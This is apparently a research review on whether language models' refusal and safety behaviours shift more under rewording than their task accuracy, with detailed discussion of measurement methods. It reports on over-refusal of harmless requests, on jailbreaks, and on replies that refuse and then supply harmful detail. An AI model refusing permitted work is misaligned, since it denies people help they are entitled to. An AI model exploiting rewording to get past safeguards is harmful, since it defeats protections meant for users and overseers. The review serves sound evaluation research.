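# Are the safety behaviours of language models more sensitive to rewording than their capabilities?

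## What is being compared, and why it matters

Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can respond differently when the same request is reworded. A model can refuse a harmful request in one wording and grant it in another, or answer a factual question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another. The question is whether rewording alone changes safety behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, more than it changes capability, such as answering correctly. Researchers have mostly studied the two separately. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, describes work on the validity of benchmarks and work on failures of safety training as literatures that usually develop in parallel.

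The answer affects how far anyone can trust a published score. A benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, normally presents each item in a single wording, the canonical prompt, but users word their requests in many ways. Psychologists test for this kind of problem with parallel-forms reliability, which requires two versions of a test with the same content to give the same result. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) applies that standard to language models and counts a result that changes with surface features alone as a failure. If safety behaviour fails the standard more badly than capability does, a safety score from canonical prompts is a weaker guide to ordinary use than an accuracy score, even when the two look equally precise. A real difference would call for changes to safety training, while one produced only by the way we measure would call for better tests.

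### Where capability and safety behaviour come from

Developers train a model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict text by training on an enormous and varied collection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that this stage uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months of computation. The result is a base model, which holds a great deal of information but simply continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may answer or produce similar questions.

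Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on chosen examples, such as requests paired with good replies. In reinforcement learning, they reward desirable outputs and penalise undesirable ones. The reward may be based on human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, on an automatic check of the answer. Developers also use post-training to instil safety behaviour, which means refusing harmful requests, being honest and avoiding harm. Capability means the ability to do a task correctly.

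Roughly speaking, capability comes from pretraining and safety from post-training, though this is less true than it used to be. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of post-training methods, holds that complex multi-step reasoning rarely emerges from pretraining alone. Meanwhile, safety work has moved earlier in training. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on that model, lists the composition of the pretraining data among the sources of improved alignment, and *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a method that begins alignment at the first token (unit of text) of pretraining.

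### Refusal, over-refusal, harmlessness and honesty

A refusal typically contains a short, often formulaic statement that the model will not help, a reason for not helping, or both. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates these two parts. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a taxonomy of refusals, finds that older models (GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models) each rely heavily on one stock sentence, while newer models vary their refusals more and give reasons. Refusals also vary in degree. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) grades replies on a scale from 1, a direct answer, through partial help and plain refusal, to 5, a reply that blocks even safe related requests. A study that records only "refused" or "answered" must choose a cutoff on this scale, and a small change that moves a reply across it counts as a complete reversal.

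Over-refusal is the opposite error, refusing a harmless request. For example, a model may refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program because the request contains the word "kill". According to *Blind Refusal* (2026), training models to refuse harmful requests also makes them refuse harmless requests that share surface features with the harmful ones.

Refusing and being harmless are related but distinct. A model can avoid harm without refusing, by giving general information or redirecting the person. It can also open with a refusal and then supply the kind of detail it appeared to withhold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports replies of the second kind, many of which the company's deliberately conservative grading flags as failures. Developers therefore often score the outcome rather than the refusal. Anthropic's harmless response rate is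 the share of harmful prompts where the reply did not facilitate the harm. Its over-refusal rate is the share of benign prompts the model declined to engage with. OpenAI's safe completion rate measures how often the reply and any actions stay within its safety policies. OpenAI tests the model without the filters that surround it in a product, which is the right way to study what the model itself has learned.

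Honesty is different from accuracy. A model that gives the wrong date for a battle because it never learned the date has a gap in capability, whereas one that first gives the right date and then changes it because a user insists has an honesty problem. MASK, a test that Anthropic uses, applies this distinction by recording what the model says it believes, putting it under pressure, and counting how often it avoids contradicting itself. Some factual tests also have a category between right and wrong. On AA-Omniscience, which tests knowledge without web access, a grader marks each answer as correct, incorrect or an abstention, and admitting ignorance scores better than guessing wrongly.

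### Answer keys and judges

Capability tests usually have an answer key, so scoring them leaves little room for opinion. A crude scoring program can still make mistakes, such as rejecting "one hundred" because it looks for "100".

Safety tests seldom have an answer key, because no single reply to a harmful request is the correct one. A person has to read and classify each reply, or, far more cheaply, a second language model, called the judge model, does so under written instructions. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) do this fairly carefully in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*. Their judge labels whether each reply declines and, separately, whether it provides operationally useful harmful content. They then compared the judge's labels on a sample of replies with those of a human who had not seen them. The rules can differ a good deal between studies.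 *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) counts a reply as "unsafe" if it contains any harmful content, whatever warnings accompany it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* measures over-refusal by sorting replies into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals, and adding the last two together.

Judge models have weaknesses that matter when testing the effects of wording. Ulurmak and Kurban list preferences for longer replies, certain layouts and replies from related models. They point out that a refusal and a compliant answer may differ in format, so a preference about format can affect a safety score. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of judge models, raises a similar concern that safety judges respond more to surface cues than to the substance of a reply. Such a judge could record a change in safety when only the style of the reply had changed.

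### What counts as a rewording

The surface form of a prompt is its wording, spelling, layout, style or language, as distinct from what it asks. The table shows one invented question in several surface forms, and the correct answer is 100 degrees in every row.

| Version | What the model receives | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | "At sea level, at what temperature in Celsius does water boil?" | Nothing |
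| Reworded | "How hot, in Celsius, does water have to get before it boils at sea level?" | Vocabulary and word order |
| Reformatted | The canonical sentence in capital letters, with the label "Question" in front | Layout and typography |
| Other chat template | The canonical sentence between a different pair of hidden markers | The wrapping around the message |

The last row needs some explanation. A chat model only continues a sequence of text, so software wraps each message in a fixed set of markers, called the chat template, that show where it begins and who is speaking. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide from a company that distributes open models, compares two models built on the same base. Mistral-7B-Instruct encloses the user's message between an opening and a closing instruction marker, while Zephyr-7B puts a marker for the speaker's role in front of it. Users of a finished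 product rarely see these markers. The guide warns that the wrong markers make performance drastically worse. This is because the model then faces a format outside its post-training. Changing the template therefore disturbs a model more than changing the phrasing does.

Ordinary rewording, the kind two people produce when they want the same thing, is easy to confuse with a change that alters the request. If a rewriter drops "at sea level" from the invented question, the answer is no longer fixed, because water boils at about 90 degrees at 3,000 metres. That mistake can be caught by checking the new question against the answer key, but a safety test has no answer key to check against. If a rewriter drops a detail from a harmful request, the new request may deserve a different reply, and in that case a model that replies differently has not been inconsistent. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*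 (2026) sorts its rewritings into three levels to make this distinction. The first level, the only one that preserves meaning, keeps every entity, event and action. The second allows the rewriter to drop one of these, and the third any number.

Other studies use different checks to keep a rewording from changing the request. Under the rewriting instructions in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, the new text may not add urgency, secrecy or suspicious framing, or exceed about twice the original length. Zhou and colleagues have their judge rate whether each rewording keeps the original intent, reasoning that a surface change can alter what a test measures unnoticed. Some cases are still borderline. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) looks for harmless requests that a model accepts in one phrasing and rejects in a near-equivalent one, and some of its rewordings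 soften or harden keywords. It is debatable whether a request with a softer keyword is still the same request.

Deliberately searching for a wording that works is a different kind of test. OpenAI defines a jailbreak as an adversarial prompt designed to get around refusal training and obtain harmful assistance. In one of its tests, automated attackers adapt to the model's replies, and the model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all n attempts. This is a sensible way to study attackers, but it reveals little about ordinary users. If each new wording had an independent 2% chance of producing a failure, a search through fifty wordings would find at least one failure about 64% of the time (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), even though the model was the same. The 64% is not comparable to an accuracy score from a single wording, because it depends on how many wordings were tried. Ulurmak and Kurban make the general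 point that an open-ended search is good for discovering failures but doesn't estimate how common they are.

### Two explanations

On one view, a model learns safety behaviour late in training and ties it to surface cues, while its capabilities rest on broad pretraining. This idea builds on *LIMA* (2023), which fine-tuned a model on 1,000 examples and proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis: a model's knowledge and capabilities come almost entirely from pretraining, and alignment (here meaning all post-training) teaches it which format to use with people. Applied to safety, the argument is roughly that pretraining presents a fact in many wordings, so the model can recognise it in a new one, whereas safety training has far fewer examples, and many of the refusals in them look alike. The easiest thing to learn may then be a link from certain words or styles of request to a stock reply,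 which breaks when the same request is reworded. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) describes a related problem, shallow safety alignment, in which training mainly changes the opening words of a response.

*LIMA* supports this view less directly than it seems to. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) objects that the early experiments tested mainly conversational style, where cosmetic changes have a large effect. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) finds the original terms too vague and offers a definition. Let C(T_δ) be the length of the shortest program that reaches score δ on task T, and C(T_δ | θ) the length of the shortest such program when it may also use a pretrained model with weights θ. The hypothesis is then that C(T_δ) is large and C(T_δ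 | θ) is small for many tasks of practical interest. The paper's tasks are mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following, so thinness in this sense is not specific to safety. A short program also doesn't have to depend on wording. A rule to refuse whatever the base model already represents as harmful would be very short, and it would be as stable as that representation. The thin-layer view therefore also requires that what the model learned late is tied to surface form.

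The rival view is that models are generally unstable under rewording, and that safety only looks worse because of how researchers measure it. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, treat prompt sensitivity, meaning large swings in performance after small and irrelevant changes to a prompt, as a broad weakness of language models. Safety tests could exaggerate this sensitivity by using unreliable judges, choosing borderline cases, or counting only the worst result from many wordings. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, show that scoring can make models look more sensitive than they are, because rigid matching marks a correct answer wrong when the model phrases it differently. Their work covers only accuracy, however, and if better scoring makes capabilities look steadier without changing the safety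 results, the gap between the two grows, which would count against the rival view.

The most direct test would give one model both safety and capability items, reword them in the same ways, score them with equal care, and subtract the changes that appear when the same prompt is run again. If safety behaviour still changed more often than capabilities, that would support the thin-layer view, while similar rates under equal scoring would support the general-instability view. Both views could be partly right, in which case the size of the remaining difference is the important result.

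Some other observations distinguish between explanations less well than they seem to. To test whether the instability they study is specific to safety, Zhou and colleagues apply the same rewordings to harmless requests. If rewording makes a model refuse harmless requests about as often as it makes the model comply with harmful ones, the cause could be either general instability or reliance on surface cues, since a rewording can add a cue to a harmless request as easily as it can remove one from a harmful request.

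Comparing behaviours by when they were learned is a better test. If late learning makes behaviour fragile, then reasoning skills from post-training should be fragile too, and safety behaviour should be more stable in models trained on safety examples during pretraining than in models trained on them only afterwards. If late-learned skills proved as stable as early ones, that would count against the thin-layer view, or at least against its claim that the order of training causes the fragility.

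## How to measure sensitivity to wording fairly

Suppose researchers give a model N items, each in k wordings, and record whether it handles each wording correctly. For a question, that means giving the right answer; for a harmless request, not refusing; and for a harmful request, avoiding unsafe compliance, meaning a response that gives usable help. Let y_ij = 1 if the model handles item i correctly under wording j and 0 otherwise, and let wording 1 be the canonical prompt. There are several reasonable ways to measure sensitivity from the resulting grid of ones and zeros, and they can give very different answers.

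### Five measures

| Measure | Formula | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Mean shift | a_j − a_1, where a_j = (1/N) Σ_i y_ij | Change in the overall score under wording j |
| Flip rate | Share of items with y_ij ≠ y_i1 | Items whose outcome changes, in either direction |
| Union rate, U | Share of items with y_ij = 0 for at least one j | Items that fail under some wording |
| Group accuracy, G | (1/N) Σ_i Π_j y_ij, which equals 1 − U | Items the model gets right under every wording |
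| Noise floor | Any measure above, with reruns of the canonical prompt in place of rewordings | Change that happens without any rewording |

Average accuracy, A, is the mean of a_j over all k wordings. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports it alongside group accuracy, because a model can score well on single prompts without being consistent across versions of the same item.

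The mean shift misses changes that cancel out. If a rewording turns 8% of items from right to wrong and 7% from wrong to right, the mean shift is −1 point and the flip rate is 15%. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in 13 models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen-3 4B scored 90.8% on the original questions and 90.7% when each question was scored by the model's most common outcome across paraphrases, but the two results differed on 5.7% of the questions.

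A flip rate also depends on what counts as a different outcome. Faghih and colleagues sort replies to factual questions into correct, incorrect and not attempted. The smallest model they tested scored 0.0% on SimpleQA, a set of such questions, yet its result on the original wording differed from its most common result 9.1% of the time. Its replies must have moved between incorrect and not attempted, which is real instability but not a loss of accuracy. Other flips are only differences in format. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) converts answers to a common form before comparing them, so that "1" and "A" do not count as a disagreement when they refer to the same option. Similarly, a safety study will find more flips if it counts every move between full help, partial help and refusal than if it counts only moves into and out of unsafe compliance.

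The measures that differ most are the average failure rate and the union rate, which is the share of items that fail under at least one wording. If a model fails on 5% of items under each of five wordings, its average failure rate is 5%, but its union rate depends on how much the failures overlap. The union rate is 5% if the same items fail every time, 22.6% (1 − 0.95⁵) if the failures are independent, and 25% if no item fails twice.

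The union rate can therefore rise while the average stays the same. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, using two Llama 2 models and 100 harmful requests, with 49 replies drawn for each request under a range of sampling settings. Under most settings, a single reply complied unsafely about 20% of the time. The share of requests with at least one unsafe reply in 49 rose as the sampling became more random, because more requests went from almost no chance of an unsafe reply to a small one. The same arithmetic applies to the search through fifty wordings. If each of K independent tries fails with probability p, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^K.

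### Change without rewording

Models often produce different text when given the same prompt twice. Part of this variation is deliberate, because a setting called temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. Setting it to zero should make the output repeatable, but rounding in the arithmetic and the way servers process requests in batches still cause differences. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran software agents built on three models ten times each on the same 500 programming tasks. The gap between an agent's best and worst run was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and a temperature of zero did not remove it.

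One of these agents had an average success rate of 34.4%. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once and 15.5% every time. If those attempts had used five different wordings, a researcher who hadn't measured the noise floor could have attributed the whole spread to wording. Long programming tasks are an extreme case, because small early differences grow as the agent works. The noise can be much lower in short replies to harmful requests. Zhou and colleagues reran 370 canonical prompts five times at temperature zero on two models, and no safe reply became unsafe. The noise floor therefore has to come from the same kind of task as the result. If the result is how often at least one of five wordings produces a behaviour, the noise floor has to be how often at least one of five runs of the same wording does.

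Noise also exaggerates the effect of rewording when a study keeps only the items that the model got right the first time. The score on those items starts at 100%, so it can only fall. An item that the model gets right 80% of the time will fail one rerun in five on average, even with the same wording. A study can correct for this by rerunning the selected items in their original wording and comparing that decline with the decline after rewording.

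Items with noisy results also tend to be sensitive to wording. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) measured how consistently each model judged unchanged scenarios before testing altered versions. Within each model, alterations were more likely to flip the verdict on scenarios that the model had judged inconsistently. This suggests that some items are borderline, so almost any disturbance can change the outcome.

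### The base-rate problem

A simple model makes the idea of a tipping point precise. Let the chance that the model handles item i correctly under wording j be

P(y_ij = 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m_ij)), with m_ij = θ_j − β_i.

Here θ_j measures how favourable the wording is, β_i measures how difficult the item is, and the margin m_ij is θ_j − β_i. The margin is the log-odds of success, ln(p / (1 − p)), so a margin of zero means a 50% chance of success. This is the Rasch model from educational testing. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a general version of it to estimate a model's scores across 100 prompt templates without running every combination.

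Suppose a rewording lowers every margin by one unit. An item that started at 99% falls 1.7 points to 97.3%, while one that started at 80% falls 20.5 points to 59.5%. The same shift causes different drops because the curve is steepest in the middle and almost flat near the ends. Its slope is p(1 − p), which is 0.16 at 80% and about 0.01 at 99%.

Switching to relative changes doesn't solve the problem. In the same example, one failure rate rises from 1% to 2.7%, a factor of 2.7, and the other from 20% to 40.5%, a factor of 2.0. The first item looked far steadier in percentage points but now looks less steady. If safety behaviour starts at 99% and capability at 80%, a writer could use the same data to argue that either one is more sensitive to rewording.

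Psychologists have met this problem in research on people. Repeating a statement makes people more likely to judge it true, and the effect usually looks largest for statements of middling plausibility. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, reanalysed data from two earlier studies and found that repetition could be adding the same amount to every statement on an underlying scale. The apparent difference would then come from converting that scale into probabilities. They used a probit curve, which differs slightly from the log-odds curve, but with either one a difference between two groups on one scale can vanish on another. Log-odds are a sensible default for comparing safety with capability, but using them still assumes something about how rewording acts.

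The base rate can bias a comparison in either direction, depending on the items. On a test of plainly harmful requests, a model usually scores near the ceiling before rewording, so the mean shift will be small even if rewording has a large underlying effect. On a test of borderline requests, the model starts with a lower score, and its safety behaviour will look fragile beside its performance on an easy mathematics test.

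A fair comparison also needs tests with similar spreads of item-level success rates, not just similar averages. For example, two tests could both start at 80%, one because every item has an 80% chance of success, and the other because four fifths of its items are nearly certain to succeed (99.9%) and the rest are nearly certain to fail (0.1%). Lowering every margin by one unit would reduce the first test's score by 20.5 points and the second's by about 0.15. Researchers can estimate the spread by running each canonical prompt many times.

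Because θ_j is the same for every item, the Rasch model can only describe wordings that make all items easier or all items harder. Modelling a wording that helps with one item and hurts with another requires an extra term for each pair of item and wording.

### Do the same items keep failing?

Group accuracy falls both when a model fails more often and when its failures spread over more items. To separate the two, suppose that each wording succeeds on a share A of items and that failures are independent. Then G = A^k. Taking logarithms gives ln G = k ln A, so

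ln G / ln A = k.

If instead every wording fails on the same items, then G = A and the ratio is 1. Between these extremes, the ratio is the number of independent wordings, each with accuracy A, that would produce the observed group accuracy. When failures are rare, the ratio is close to the union rate divided by the average failure rate, which is easier to interpret. Geneticists use a similar quantity when they test many correlated genetic markers. In *Selecting predictive biomarkers from genomic data*, 14,594 correlated markers needed about the same statistical correction as 13,700 independent ones.

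The table applies the ratio to four invented sets of results. Each has five wordings and an average accuracy of 95%.

| Pattern of failures | Group accuracy | Union rate | ln G / ln A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every wording fails on the same 5% of items | 95% | 5% | 1 |
| Each wording fails on 5% of items, independently | 77.4% | 22.6% | 5 |
| One wording fails on 25% of items, the others never fail | 75% | 25% | 5.6 |
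| Four wordings fail on the same 3%, the fifth on those and another 10% | 87% | 13% | 2.7 |

In the last two rows, one especially hard wording raises the ratio. In the third pattern, the ratio exceeds the number of wordings. In the fourth, it is 2.7 even though the failures overlap as much as possible. A study that reports the ratio should therefore also report the accuracy for each wording.

Noise and base rates still affect the ratio. The programming agent's reruns had an average accuracy of 34.4% and a group accuracy of 15.5%, which gives a ratio of about 1.7 without any rewording. Base rates matter because failures overlap less often when accuracy is close to 100%. Suppose an item succeeds whenever a normally distributed margin is above zero, and its five wordings share half of the variation in that margin. The ratio is then about 2.6 when average accuracy is 50%, but about 4 when it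 is just under 99%. A higher ratio for safety than for capability is therefore good evidence of a difference only if their base rates are similar.

### Worst wording and best wording

People usually hold safety and capability to different standards. One harmful answer can do damage even if the model would have refused four other versions of the request, so safety researchers look for the wording that produces the worst answer. Capability researchers often ask what the model can do at its best. *State of What Art?* (2024) recommends that developers who will build one fixed instruction into a product use the score of the best-performing instruction, and that those who want to know how robust a model is use the average over instructions. Faghih and colleagues go further and count a question as within the model's "maximum capability" if the model answers at least one version correctly.

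It is reasonable to credit a model with a capability if it succeeds under any wording, and with a safety behaviour only if it succeeds under every wording. But using the two standards together would make almost any model look capable and unsafe. If a model succeeds 80% of the time under each of five independent wordings, it succeeds at least once on 99.97% of items (1 − 0.2⁵) and every time on 32.8% (0.8⁵). Reporting the first figure for capability and the second for safety would show a large gap between two behaviours that are equally sensitive to wording.

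The gap between best and worst is large in practice too. In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024), Llama-2-70B-chat scored 0.549 at its best across different wordings, 0.094 at its worst and 0.292 on average. The model is older, and the scores are for ordinary tasks unrelated to safety.

The "at least once" standard also overstates the knowledge of a model that guesses. On multiple-choice questions with four options, five independent random guesses include the right answer 76% of the time. Open-ended questions like those Faghih and colleagues use reduce this problem, since a random guess is rarely right, but success on one wording in five is still weak evidence that the model knows the answer.

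Two papers offer ways to report best and worst performance separately. Maia Polo and colleagues estimate the distribution of scores across prompts. They read the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, the median as typical performance, and the 5th percentile as the low end for an inexperienced user. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) separates aptitude, the 90th percentile of repeated runs, from unreliability, the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. A drop in the average from 90% to 60% could reflect lower aptitude, lower reliability or both. Either method would work for comparing safety with capability, provided researchers use the same percentiles for both.

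### What a fair comparison needs

A direct test of whether safety is more sensitive to rewording than capability has six requirements: the same disturbance on both sides, a noise floor, a judge unaffected by wording, matched starting rates, rewordings verified to preserve meaning, and a benign control. Few studies meet all six.

Applying the same disturbance to safety and capability prompts means using the same number of wordings, producing them by the same method, and changing the same part of the prompt. *The Unsampled Truth* (2026) divides a prompt into the task instruction, the wording of the item and the response options, each of which has several valid forms. Rewording a general instruction such as "choose one answer" is a different disturbance from rewording the question. A harmful request often has no separate instruction, so rewording one is most naturally compared with rewording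 a capability question. In their survey, Ulurmak and Kurban avoided comparing numbers between papers when differences in protocol changed the quantity being estimated, and comparisons between safety and capability results call for the same caution.

Sample size limits what a matched comparison can detect. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the noise that arises when a model answers the same question differently on each run from the noise that comes from the choice of questions. Averaging over reruns reduces the first kind, and comparing results on the same questions reduces the second. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an ordinary comparison of two models that score around 50% can detect a difference only if it is at least about 11 points. With paired questions and averaging, 2 to 4 points are enough. A study of rewording can pair each item with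 its own reworded version, but it cannot pair a harmful request with a mathematics problem. If a safety test and a capability test have 400 items each, and rewording changes the outcome on about 10% of items in each, the standard error of the difference between those rates is about 2.1 points, so a gap of less than about 4 points could easily be due to chance.

Checking that a rewording keeps its meaning matters most when a score takes the union over paraphrases, because a single bad paraphrase can then make the whole item count as unstable. Faghih and colleagues discard paraphrases that share too many words with the original, then check the rest with a language model and with a second program that tests whether each version implies the other. Human annotators agreed that 92% to 98% of the resulting pairs asked exactly the same thing, depending on the dataset. Even at 98%, about one in ten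 sets of five paraphrases would contain at least one that the annotators thought was different, if such errors are independent. The check is harder for safety prompts. Zhou and colleagues note that no standard benchmark exists for judging whether a reworded harmful request keeps its intent, and that using the same judge for this check and for scoring risks circularity.

A judge's errors can make a model look sensitive to wording when it is not. In a formula from Chouldechova and colleagues, the expected measured rate of unsafe compliance is TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where α is the true rate, TPR is the share of unsafe replies that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of safe replies that it wrongly flags. Suppose α is 10% under two wordings and the judge catches 90% of unsafe replies under both, but wrongly flags 2% of safe replies under one and 6% under the other. The measured rates are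 then 10.8% and 14.4%. Errors that do not depend on wording also inflate the union rate, which counts a request as unsafe if any of its wordings gets a reply judged unsafe. A judge that wrongly flags 5% of safe replies at random would give a perfectly safe model a union rate of 22.6% over five wordings. Such errors are much rarer when answers are scored against a key, as in capability tests, so the same measure can exaggerate sensitivity more for safety than for capability.

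The judge's instructions are another source of variation. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) scored six models using a single judge model with 12 versions of its instructions. The measured rate of harmful responses for DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Versions that differed only in phrasing moved a model's rate by 10.8 points on average, which is larger than many effects that researchers try to detect in rewording studies. Researchers should at least keep the judge's instructions fixed across wordings, and preferably repeat the analysis with several versions. They should also check the judge's agreement with human labels separately for each kind of rewording, since good overall agreement can hide poor agreement on one kind.

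A benign control, which applies the same rewordings to harmless requests, helps distinguish a model that has become more willing to help with everything from one that has become worse at recognising harm. If a model refuses whenever a request looks harmful enough, a rewording that makes every request look slightly less harmful will increase unsafe compliance and reduce over-refusal. A rewording that makes harmful and harmless requests harder to tell apart will increase both. Unsafe compliance rises in either case, so results from harmful requests alone cannot show which change occurred. The harmless requests should resemble the harmful ones in topic and have similar starting rates, for the reasons given above. Zhou and colleagues used harmful and harmless sets that covered different topics, and they treat the similarity between the two rates of change as only suggestive.

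## How much task accuracy changes when a question is reworded

Early studies found that small changes to a prompt could greatly change accuracy. According to Faghih and colleagues, Sclar and colleagues (2023) shifted accuracy by up to 76 percentage points by reformatting prompts without changing their meaning. Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) found significant differences in accuracy between versions of the same task instruction, so they argue in *State of What Art?* for testing models on many prompts. Format can also change how models rank. Hua and colleagues describe a case in which labelling the answer options with numbers instead of letters reversed the ranking of four open models on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

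More recent studies mostly find that average accuracy changes by only a few points. Results on individual questions are much less stable.

### Scoring errors that look like sensitivity

Hua and colleagues argue that much of the early instability came from scoring. They criticise both rigid answer matching and log-likelihood scoring. Log-likelihood scoring treats the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, even if the model would have begun its reply in some other way.

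To test this, they gave seven models questions from six benchmarks under 12 versions of the instructions. They scored the answers with the usual methods and also with a judge model that was given the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy under log-likelihood scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 versions, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, its accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The judge made little difference on MATH, a set of competition problems, because the usual scoring there already recognises equivalent expressions.

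Maiti and Chowdhury, in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, show how a strict scoring rule could produce such swings. They asked eight models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, to sort 4,000 news excerpts into four categories and return the answer in JSON, a structured data format. Under one rewording of the instructions, the share of Qwen2.5-7B's replies that contained readable JSON fell from 98.6% to 31.2%, but the model still chose the same category as before for 94.1% of excerpts. A program that accepted only valid JSON would have recorded a large drop in accuracy.

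Maiti and Chowdhury also ran the original instructions three times to measure how often the category changed without rewording. For Falcon3-7B, the category varied across the three runs for 6.2% of excerpts, which implies roughly 4% between any two runs. Rewording the instructions changed the category for 4.3% to 4.9%, so it may have added almost nothing to this variation. For Qwen2.5-7B, rewording changed the category for about 5% to 6%, compared with roughly 1.5% between two runs of the original instructions.

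Some instability remains even with better scoring. For each benchmark, Hua and colleagues had people mark one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 versions of the instructions. The model was either always right or always wrong on 73% of questions, and for the other 27%, its result depended on the instructions. The share that changed ranged from 12% on SimpleQA to 48% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. The 27% is the fairer figure to compare with a safety study that counts any failure among several wordings, although Hua and colleagues present the 73% as evidence of stability. Individual results can change even when average accuracy barely moves, as with Gemma-2, whose result changed on 14% of the sampled ARC-Challenge questions.

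### Rewording the question itself

Hua and colleagues changed only the instructions. Rewording the questions seems to lower average accuracy more. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, tested two 7-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, on about 600 ARC questions. Each model paraphrased the questions for the other. Accuracy fell by 6 to 10 points in all four comparisons. On the easier questions, Qwen2.5 fell from 90% to 84% and Mistral from 84% to 74%. However, manual checks showed that some paraphrases had added or dropped information, and the rigid answer format seems to have caused some of the errors, so the effect of rewording alone may be smaller.

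In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) tested 34 models on almost 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, adding five paraphrases of each question. On average, a model gave more than one answer across the six wordings for 15% to 30% of questions. Most models also scored lower on the paraphrases (28 of the 34 on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects), but their ranking hardly changed.

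The 15% to 30% figure includes switches from one wrong option to another, so it doesn't exactly measure lost accuracy. It also includes models that were stable only because they weren't really answering the questions. Four of the 34 models had the same scores as one another on all six benchmarks, all between 22% and 27%, as would happen if they always chose the same option number.

The most carefully checked rewordings come from a medical study, *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026). A language model rewrote 200 medical questions in ten ways each, for example by expanding abbreviations or replacing clinical terms with everyday ones. Three programs that test whether one text implies another, two judge models and a clinician then filtered these down to 1,761 rewordings. Sixteen open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters changed their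 answers on 7% to 17% of the rewordings, depending on the model and the dataset. On 15% to 37% of questions, the model was right under some wordings and wrong under others. Reframing the question and swapping clinical for everyday terms caused the most changes, while editing abbreviations or switching between active and passive voice caused fewer.

Alkaeed and colleagues ran the models in a compressed form that stores each weight in 4 bits, as Navarro Carranza did, and compression accounts for some of the instability. At full precision, Llama-3.1-8B's correctness depended on wording for 12% of the diagnostic questions, compared with 20% after compression. Most of the other models they retested changed less.

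Lunardi and colleagues and Alkaeed and colleagues both took answers from the model's next-token probabilities, which is close to the scoring that Hua and colleagues criticise. The problem is probably less serious in these two studies because they reworded only the question and kept the instructions and answer options the same. A scoring error should therefore affect all wordings of a question in much the same way. The method also involves no random sampling, so there is little noise between runs.

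### Right at least once and right every time

Faghih and colleagues reworded the questions in four benchmarks. A model's average score over all wordings was usually within 5 points of its original score and never more than 7.3 points away. Scores fell much more when a model had to answer a question correctly under every wording to get credit, as the results for GPT-4.1 show.

| Benchmark | Original wording | Average over wordings | Right under every wording |
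|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | 38.3% | 37.4% | 25.0% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 76.3% | 73.7% | 58.5% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.0% | 89.7% | 70.0% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 94.4% | 90.5% | 84.6% |

Some models' scores rose by up to 30 percentage points when a question counted as correct if the model answered it correctly under at least one wording. Faghih and colleagues conclude that models often have the knowledge to answer but do not retrieve it reliably.

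The drop from 94% to 70% on GSM8K probably overstates the effect of wording. Human annotators approved 92.4% of GSM8K's paraphrases, the lowest rate for any of the benchmarks. With an average of 8.4 paraphrases per question, about half of the questions would have at least one faulty paraphrase if faults are independent (1 − 0.924^8.4 ≈ 0.49). Faulty paraphrases would also help explain why average accuracy on GSM8K fell by a similar amount, 3.3 to 6.4 points, in models of very different ability, since a question that has lost a necessary detail is hard for any model.

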